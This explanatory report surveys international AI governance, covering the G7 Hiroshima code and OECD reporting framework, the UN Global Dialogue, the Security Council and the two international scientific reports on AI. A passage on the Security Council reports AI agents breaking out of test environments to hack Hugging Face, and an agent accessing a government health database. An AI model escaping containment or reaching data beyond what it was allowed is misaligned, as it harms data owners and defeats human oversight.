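G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they issued 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a more detailed code of conduct. In December the G7 added principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the process but wants binding laws.

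The code lists 11 voluntary actions. Developers should look for risks before release and watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should report publicly on their systems, share information about incidents, adopt a risk management policy and protect their models from theft. The remaining actions cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems, technical standards, and safeguards for the data that goes into a system. The code is broader than the Seoul commitments, but it does not include setting a threshold at which a company would stop.

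Japan set up a Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process. It had 66 members by March 2026, including developing countries such as Kenya and Indonesia. Membership shows support for the code but does not oblige a government to make its companies follow it. A separate Partners' Community of 38 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and the World Bank, helps promote the process.

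### From code to questionnaire

G7 ministers met in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 and asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between July and September with 20 organisations in ten countries. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025 and presented it at the Paris AI summit a few days later.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The examples below paraphrase the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

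| Section | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Do outside experts help to assess risks? |
| Managing risks and security | How does the organisation protect unreleased models? |
| Transparency about AI systems | Does it publish the results of safety tests? |
| Governance and incidents | Does it report incidents publicly? |
| Identifying AI content | Does it use watermarks or labels? |
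| Safety research | What is it doing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | Does it support training in digital skills? |

The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That is a small burden for Microsoft, though the estimate is probably too low for a large company whose lawyers, engineers and security staff all have to agree on the answers.

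### Who can report, and who checks

An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or a country that has adhered to the OECD AI Principles. By giving the job to the OECD, the G7 limited the framework mostly to countries with ties to the OECD. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that companies from 13 countries in the Friends Group could not report, although three of those countries might qualify through the EU. The United Arab Emirates is one of the 13, so its developer G42 cannot submit a report to the OECD, although it can publish a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. Chinese developers are not eligible either.

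The OECD publishes every report in full on its OECD.AI website. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff first check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The organisation itself attests that its answers are true, and the staff do not check this.

The same rules allow the OECD to remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report or letting more than a year pass without a new one. The Seoul commitments lack even this limited penalty. But the rules do not assign anyone to look for false statements, so the OECD would probably have to rely on a journalist, competitor or former employee to find them.

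Reports that nobody verifies can still be useful, but their value depends heavily on how specific they are. A company takes a risk if it makes a specific public statement that is false, and its customers can hold it to what it wrote.

### An empty answer and an informative one

The first question asked how organisations "define and/or classify different types of risks related to AI". In its report, Anthropic (2025) answered by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its website. It answered the next question, on how it identifies and evaluates risks, in the same way.

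An informative answer would give the definition, as OpenAI's safety policy does for its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. Readers could then disagree with the definition, compare it with another company's or ask whether a particular model meets it, which they can't do when the answer is only a link.

Anthropic had published a good deal about its risk policies elsewhere and may have seen no point in copying it into a form. But a company can change its website at any time. That would change the substance of the report but not its date, and readers might no longer be able to find out what the company promised in 2025.

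Bogen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brookings Institution or the Center for Democracy & Technology, read the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and found that a third relied heavily on links. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, though they could easily have given more.

The wording of the questions was part of the problem. Many were about whether an organisation did something, so it was easy to answer yes. On privacy, companies tended to reply that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data.

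### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises an analysis of the first 20 reports and is positive about them. Larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole, and developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told people when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Several participants found that writing the report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together.

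That last benefit is plausible and does not depend on anyone else reading the report. The other findings describe what companies wrote about themselves, so they are weaker evidence of what the companies do.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused mainly on specific models. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well their safeguards worked.

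These problems are serious because the G7 and the OECD set up the framework partly so that people could compare companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all help fund Brookings and had submitted reports, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports. According to the OECD, they thought a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. This concern is reasonable, since a company that admitted a weakness might score worse than one that hid it. But without any comparison, a careful company gains little by writing a better report than a careless one does. As a compromise, Bogen and colleagues suggest more structured questions, examples of good answers, and a statement of which parts an outside auditor has checked.

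Few people seem to have used the reports so far. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so awareness among the wider public is presumably lower.

### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, at an event in Paris the day before a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Version 2.0 combines written and multiple-choice answers and indicates which questions suit model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. It also covers AI agents. For the first question, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now lets organisations tick a box to say that they maintain an internal classification of risks. This makes answers easier to compare, but readers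 learn even less about the classification from a tick than from a link to it.

The new version attracted more organisations. The OECD had published 35 reports in 2026 by late November, compared with 25 in all of 2025.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
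| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 2 (Denmark, Israel) | 1 (Luxembourg) |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

France accounts for all of the net increase. It held the G7 presidency in 2026, and its government promoted the launch. Similarly, Japan, which started the process, had supplied the most reports the year before. Governments can evidently persuade their own companies to take part, but the effect may fade when the presidency passes to the United States in 2027.

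Sixteen of the organisations that reported in 2025 reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, did not. By late November, all nine had gone more than a year without a new report, and their old reports were still on the OECD's website.

Cohere is the only one of the 19 newcomers that had signed the Seoul commitments. The others include the operator of the Paris metro and a legal research company. A South Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. The OECD wanted this variety, and a school or transport company that thinks carefully about its use of AI may well avoid some harm. But more reports from organizations like these add little to what the public knows about the most capable models.

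The most important absentees are Meta and xAI, which are eligible but have not reported in either year. IBM has not reported, although it belongs to the Partners' Community. Only six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have submitted a report.

Mistral has promised a report. It was among the organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 pledges. Fewer than half of those organisations had published a report by late November, although the OECD had set a deadline of 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Companies can submit at any time, so some of the others may only be late.

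### Évian: executives at lunch, no mention of the code

In their declaration of 29 May, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' approaches to risk more consistent (G7, 2026). They also planned talks with the OECD and the international network of testing institutes on how to compare different ways of assessing AI risk.

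Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Évian. Tanner and colleagues noted that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts. At the 2025 summit in Canada, by contrast, the leaders had said they would build on the process to foster trust in AI.

AI was still prominent at Évian. France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders on 17 June. Meta and Mistral had never submitted a Hiroshima report, so the lunch would have been a good opportunity to ask them for one.

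The leaders had a more urgent problem, which a questionnaire about risk management could not help with. On 12 June, the United States had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. The other governments had just seen how easily the United States could cut off their access to American AI.

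The summit produced nine statements with 182 commitments, by the G7 Research Group's count. Two of the statements show what the leaders wanted from AI policy:

- The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. It also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information because of recent developments in frontier models.
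- The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) urged companies to make chatbots safer for children through default settings, parental controls and age checks.

In their call on minors, the leaders observed that research "benefits from" shared data and common standards for assessing AI models, with the aim of measuring effects on children's safety. Bitter overstates what they signed by crediting them with agreeing to share data and adopt common standards.

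Reading too much into the missing reference would also be a mistake, because the leaders had wars and an energy crisis to deal with and ministers had endorsed the framework only days before. The OECD continued its work regardless and published 31 reports on 2 October. Without the leaders, the process loses pressure on companies that would rather not take part, and the OECD can apply little of its own.

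### Due diligence and complaints

The OECD also influences companies through its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which give outsiders a larger role. First adopted in 1976, the Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, labour and the environment. Companies should carry out due diligence, which means finding out what harm their business might cause or contribute to, dealing with it and explaining publicly what they have done. A 2023 update made clear that this includes harm from developing, selling and using technology.

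The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI applies this approach to AI. Secretary-General Mathias Cormann presented it in New Delhi in February 2026 as help for companies facing a growing number of rules, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. The OECD's general method has six steps:

1. Make responsible conduct part of the company's policies and management.
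2. Identify actual and possible harms, including those involving suppliers and customers.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether this works.
5. Report on it publicly.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where the company caused or contributed to harm.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is designed to fit with the guidance, so a company can use much of the same work for both. The guidance's sixth step goes further than the framework's questionnaire, which has questions about how companies handle incidents but none about compensating the people harmed.

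Companies do not have to follow the Guidelines, but each government that adheres to them must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints about companies. The OECD Council imposed this duty through a binding decision, a type of instrument it chose not to use for AI. Trade unions, campaign groups and affected people can complain. The office first decides whether the case deserves further examination and, if so, offers mediation. If mediation fails, the office publishes a statement, usually with recommendations. Some offices also rule on whether the company breached the Guidelines.

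In February 2013, Privacy International and four other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, a company associated with the spyware FinFisher. They alleged that Bahrain's government had used the software against activists and that Gamma had helped make this possible.

Mediation did not produce a settlement. In its final statement of December 2014, the contact point said it could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. But it found that the company lacked a human rights policy and adequate due diligence, contrary to the Guidelines, and recommended introducing both. It also criticised the company's conduct during the proceedings.

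The complainants got an official finding against Gamma after almost two years. They did not get compensation for the activists or an order to stop selling the software, because a contact point can grant neither. It also cannot force a company to hand over documents, which matters most in cases like this one, where only the company has the evidence. Governments can add their own consequences. Canada, for example, can withdraw its trade support from a company that refuses to take part.

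Someone harmed by an AI system could use the same procedure against a multinational company that operates in or from one of these countries, including a Chinese company that does business in Europe. The complainant could use the company's Hiroshima report as evidence by comparing what the company told the OECD with what it did, though a vague report would help little.

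## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries but produced no text for governments to adopt. Its main written result was a summary by the two ambassadors who chaired it. Governments are supposed to reach an agreement of their own in 2027.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The resolution encouraged governments to develop rules and safeguards, and asked them to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. It applied only to non-military AI.

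China led the second resolution, 78/311 of 1 July, on cooperation in capacity-building. It called on richer countries to help poorer ones with AI skills and infrastructure. It also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, probably in response to American limits on chip exports.

The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote, so neither power opposed the other's text. The two texts overlapped, since the American one also covered the gap between rich and poor countries. But the difference in emphasis between safety and capacity has continued in the Global Dialogue.

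### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Secretary-General António Guterres had set up an expert advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), compared participation in seven AI governance efforts outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, the most possible because one of the efforts was a G7 statement. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none, which is a good argument for a forum that every country can join.

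The advisory body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings
- an exchange where standards bodies could coordinate their work
- a network of centres for capacity-building
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for governing AI training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

It did not propose a new international agency for AI, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks became more serious.

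World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, a few days after the report came out. They promised to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, but they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing rather than creating a fund. The network of centres is going ahead. According to the United Nations transcript, one of its organisers, a researcher from Senegal, said in Geneva that the participating centres had drafted a framework for working together.

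The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to further negotiations, and the dialogue became yearly instead of twice-yearly.

### What changed in the negotiations

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations in 2025. Their successive drafts show that governments agreed fairly easily on what to discuss, but less easily on what the discussions should lead to.

| Text | Topics | Outcome | Military AI |
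|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision | Six | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact | Only a remark that the Compact covers the non-military domain |
| Third revision, June 2025 | Seven, with open-source software, open data and open models added | A separate resolution on AI governance before the review | The resolution "does not touch" military development or use |
| Fourth revision, July 2025 | The same seven | A negotiated declaration that companies and civil society could also endorse | The exclusion also covers the activities of the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue |
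| Final text, August 2025 | The same seven | Consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings" | As in the fourth revision |

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* listed "capacity gaps" as a topic without explanation. In the third revision, this became a long clause on developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing. The change suited the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries for which capacity-building was a core priority.

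The most ambitious planned outcome, in June, was a full General Assembly resolution. The United Nations' fourth revision reduced this to a declaration, and the final text dropped the declaration but kept the phrase "common understandings". Companies and civil society could have endorsed the declaration. Under the final text they have no say in approving the common understandings, though governments must take their contributions into account.

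The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not call for a vote on the AI resolution, although at the same meeting it called for one on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

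The United States spoke out against the Dialogue in the Security Council on 24 September, the day before the UN launched it in New York, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

### Military AI

The exclusion of military AI became broader during the talks. In June it applied to the resolution. From July it also applied to the work of the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, so the Panel should not assess military uses and the co-chairs should not put them on the agenda. The exclusion probably made consensus easier, since governments with advanced armed forces are reluctant to discuss military AI in a meeting of 193 states with companies and campaigners present.

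Some speakers still raised military uses of AI. Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening in Geneva, as Tanner and colleagues report. Iraq's communications minister said AI should be a tool for life and not for developing lethal weapons. But none of the thematic discussions was about warfare.

The UN deals with military AI mainly in two other places. One is the General Assembly's First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security. The other is a group of government experts in Geneva that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up an agreement.

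Governing civilian and military AI separately has drawbacks. CFG, a European think tank, argued in its submission to the Dialogue that people are handing over control to AI fastest in defence and security, where the EU's AI Act does not apply. Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to both a bank and an army.

### The mandate

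The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes the Dialogue as a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The discussions should help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and close digital divides between and within countries. They should cover seven topics:

1. The development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems.
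2. Gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing.
3. The social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI.
4. The interoperability and compatibility of different approaches to governance.
5. Respect for human rights, and their protection and promotion.
6. Transparency, accountability and robust human oversight, in a manner that complies with international law.
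7. The development of open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event, and alternates between Geneva and New York. Each session must include a plenary for all participants with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. This gives them considerable influence over the agenda, though less than the host of an AI summit, who also decides whom to invite.

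The resolution does not call on governments to report on their AI policies or follow any standard, and a government can ignore what people say at the Dialogue without breaking any commitment.

### How the co-chairs set the agenda

The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. From January 2026 they held six months of consultations, online and in person, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of participant.

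Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, as Tanner and colleagues and IT-Online both report. The governments' choice makes sense because most of their countries have no companies that train frontier models. A safety standard for those models would mainly bind others, while computing power and training would help their own citizens. This ranking does not mean that governments consider safety unimportant. The figures come from people and organisations that chose to respond, so they are not a survey of world opinion.

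The submissions asked for very different kinds of meeting:

- Campaigners from developing countries wanted governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow (Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).
- CCIA (2026), an American trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".
- The OECD (2026) offered its definitions and its data on AI investment, jobs and incidents.

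The co-chairs combined the seven topics into four themes, in this order: AI's opportunities and implications; AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights, transparency and oversight. The resolution lists safety first. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, thought that putting opportunities and divides first reflected an assumption that more access to AI is always good. The order also matched what governments had asked for.

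The co-chairs invited both governments and non-governmental participants to apply to lead a discussion theme, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Costa Rica's science and technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety theme with Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI.

### Who came to Geneva

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. Some accounts give 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, but Tammsaar gave these as registration figures at the closing ceremony. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states were at the table, but there were 163 delegations, so at least 30 states must have been missing.

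The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta call the country absent, which is not quite right, but its speaker was an adviser at a meeting that dozens of ministers attended. A month earlier, a State Department official had said that the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

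China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on AI divides, according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres named four priorities at the opening: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

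### What governments said

Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January that the Dialogue should not become "two days of scripted national statements". Each theme had its own discussion with outside speakers, so it did not quite become that. But the ministers' statements continued into the second afternoon, and the meeting still overran. At the closing, López said she hoped there would be more time to listen to all the speakers.

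Thailand offered itself as a testing ground for AI governance. Chile proposed an international network of sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Germany announced a national institute for AI safety and security.

Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Countries could keep their own rules but would use shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. This is one of the more promising ideas from Geneva because it does not require governments to agree on how strict the rules should be. The OECD already has much of the material needed.

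Human rights were more divisive. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to them in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. However, Indonesia, a member of the Group of 77, said in its own statement that human rights must remain at the heart of AI governance. A joint statement for more than 130 countries tends to leave out points that some of them dislike.

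EJIL: Talk! saw universal access to AI as the theme most likely to lead to commitments. Nearly every government in Geneva could support wider access, partly because they did not all mean the same thing by it:

- The United States wants other countries to adopt AI, preferably American AI.
- Russia's deputy digital minister complained about restrictions by chipmakers and cloud providers.
- The Maldives asked for digital foundations and "local capability rather than permanent dependency".
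- Indonesia put it as "capacity before compliance".

Wider access could therefore become another subject on which governments agree in general but do little. A programme in which a named donor gave computing time to a particular group of countries would be a better sign of progress.

### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the session. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

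1. AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging effects on society. Countries need to weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them will take investment and cooperation.
3. Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially the protection of children from harm.
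4. Governing AI requires countries to cooperate with each other and with companies and civil society. The UN is well placed to host this work because its membership is universal.

Few governments would object to any of this. None of the four areas specifically addresses the dangers of the most capable models, although most groups outside government had ranked safety first and one of the four themes was devoted to it.

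The summary is also the co-chairs' own assessment, which governments did not have to approve. This allowed López and Tammsaar to record that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those three issues cover most of what governments would need to agree on before they could do much together.

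Child protection may be the exception, because governments that disagree about human rights in general can still agree that chatbots should not harm children. It stood out among the themes the co-chairs highlighted, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The G7 leaders had chosen the same subject three weeks before the Geneva meeting.

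### AI in the General Assembly and the Security Council

Two weeks after the summary came out, world leaders met in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

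The Security Council discussed severe risk in more depth than the Dialogue had. On 23 September, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Recent incidents made the meeting more urgent. The Scientific Panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

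Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States can veto any Council resolution, so binding measures are unlikely while it holds this view. The Council can still call meetings quickly after an incident, whereas the Dialogue cannot because it meets on one fixed date a year.

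### Critics and defenders

In late July, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue as an important start but found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little say in it, and that other participants had few chances to talk directly with governments. They also asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. The UN could fix these practical problems before May, though better access for speakers from poor countries would cost money.

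The coalitions' larger request was for the co-chairs to list "red lines", uses of AI for which a ban or moratorium is appropriate, such as biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. They argued that the American-led resolution of 2024 already supports such bans. That resolution asks governments to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it does not name any such systems. The coalitions' proposed list also includes AI that enables lethal force, which the Dialogue's mandate largely excludes.

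None of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence is a prohibition. Not all governments mentioned human rights in their statements, so they were unlikely to agree on which AI systems violate human rights.

Aneja and Gupta make the more basic objection that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva, and that the Dialogue has no authority to make anyone act on them. The Dialogue also rarely identified who was responsible for the harms, whether frontier AI companies or governments that use AI for surveillance. Aneja and Gupta want it to work towards mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines.

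Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) reply in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that Geneva was a first step and that much of the material for common rules already exists. They propose that the UN combine the OECD principles, the G7 code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation and existing technical standards into a common baseline for safety. They also want a formal way for the Scientific Panel's evidence to reach the negotiations, and a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for participants from poorer countries.

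A common baseline would help a country that is writing its first AI law and lacks the staff to compare five international texts. It would help less with frontier AI. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want companies to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but the documents they would combine contain no such thresholds. The Seoul commitments leave each company to set its own.

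Chatham House, a British think tank, defends the Dialogue while accepting that the UN cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. It thinks the UN can help other countries make their rules compatible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance in several places without repeating expensive tests. It also warns that this effort could fragment the rules further if the UN handles it badly.

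As critics say, the Geneva session changed nobody's obligations, but the resolution never gave the Dialogue the power to do that. It is fairer to judge the first session by whether it made an agreement in 2027 more likely. It brought many governments into a discussion that had mostly taken place without them, and it produced a few practical proposals. However, the areas of convergence are so general that the next co-chairs will have to do most of the work of turning them into an agreement.

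### New York, May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the new co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website.

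Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. Besides running the session and writing a summary, they must hold the consultations in which governments are to agree on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. They also have less time. Tammsaar said the first team had worked for 249 days by the end of the Geneva session, and the new co-chairs will have had 200 by the end of theirs.

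The common understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution places this review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation also gives September, although Tanner and colleagues say the review coincides with the May session. The resolution sets no deadline for the consultations before September, so the co-chairs could continue them over the summer.

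The resolution does not specify how long or detailed the common understandings should be, or what happens if governments cannot agree. The United States might accept a short, general text, as it did in New Delhi, but would find it much harder to accept one that sets a safety baseline or creates a new body. Other governments could go ahead without the United States, but the result would lack the support of the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

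### Will the Dialogue continue after 2027?

People who follow the Dialogue disagree about whether its mandate extends beyond the second session. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought it was mandated to meet only once more, but the UN's website describes it as taking place "each year".

The resolution better supports the UN's reading. In it, the Assembly "decides to convene the Dialogue annually" and sets no end date. The resolution names places and events only for 2026 and 2027, but it describes these as where the Dialogue will "initially" take place, a word that negotiators added in the third revision. They also added that sessions should alternate between Geneva and New York, which suggests that they expected more than two.

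The other reading is based on the final paragraph, which states that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference during the Compact review. This could mean that the mandate needs renewing, but it more naturally means that the Assembly can change or end an arrangement that would otherwise continue. The second revision had used the firmer "shall" for the Assembly's review of the Panel and the Dialogue.

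The legal question may matter less in practice than political support. A third session would need co-chairs, a UN event to meet alongside, and donors, because the Dialogue has no budget of its own. The Dialogue will also have to work with a new Secretary-General, as Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House points out that a successor could not abolish the Dialogue, which belongs to the General Assembly, but could give it a lower priority.

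## Two international scientific reports on AI

The Scientific Panel reviews research on AI for all UN members and reports to the Global Dialogue each year. The summit series has its own scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which dates from the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

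The latest Safety Report came out in February 2026 and the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July. They draw on much of the same research, and neither recommends policies. They differ more in who chose their authors and how much they cover.

### Who is behind each report

| | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The British government, as host of the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
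| Money and staff | A secretariat from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | Donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; staff from several UN bodies |
| Authors | A team of more than 30 writers under the chair | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years |
| Role of governments | They nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | They appoint the members but do not approve the findings |
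| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Main readers | Policymakers, especially at the AI summits | All UN members, through the Global Dialogue |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff from the British institute and five from Mila, which Bengio founded, so Britain presumably bears much of the cost. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a permanent international home for the report.

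The Safety Report, which began at a summit, has advisers from about 30 countries and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The OECD also supplied four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The 2026 edition lists China among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States. American researchers still wrote a good deal of it, and nearly all the writers work in North America or Europe.

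The advisers give technical feedback and cannot block a finding. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, which sets out the procedures for the first edition, gives the chair the final say. If the experts cannot agree, the report can record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Companies also comment on drafts. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses.

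### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN invited applications for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI between 25 September and 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 of them. The selection criteria included expertise in AI, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. The UN also considered nominations from governments.

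The final list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. No country could have more than two members, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. The Panel is more varied than the team behind the Safety Report, with members from countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Iran, Pakistan and Uganda.

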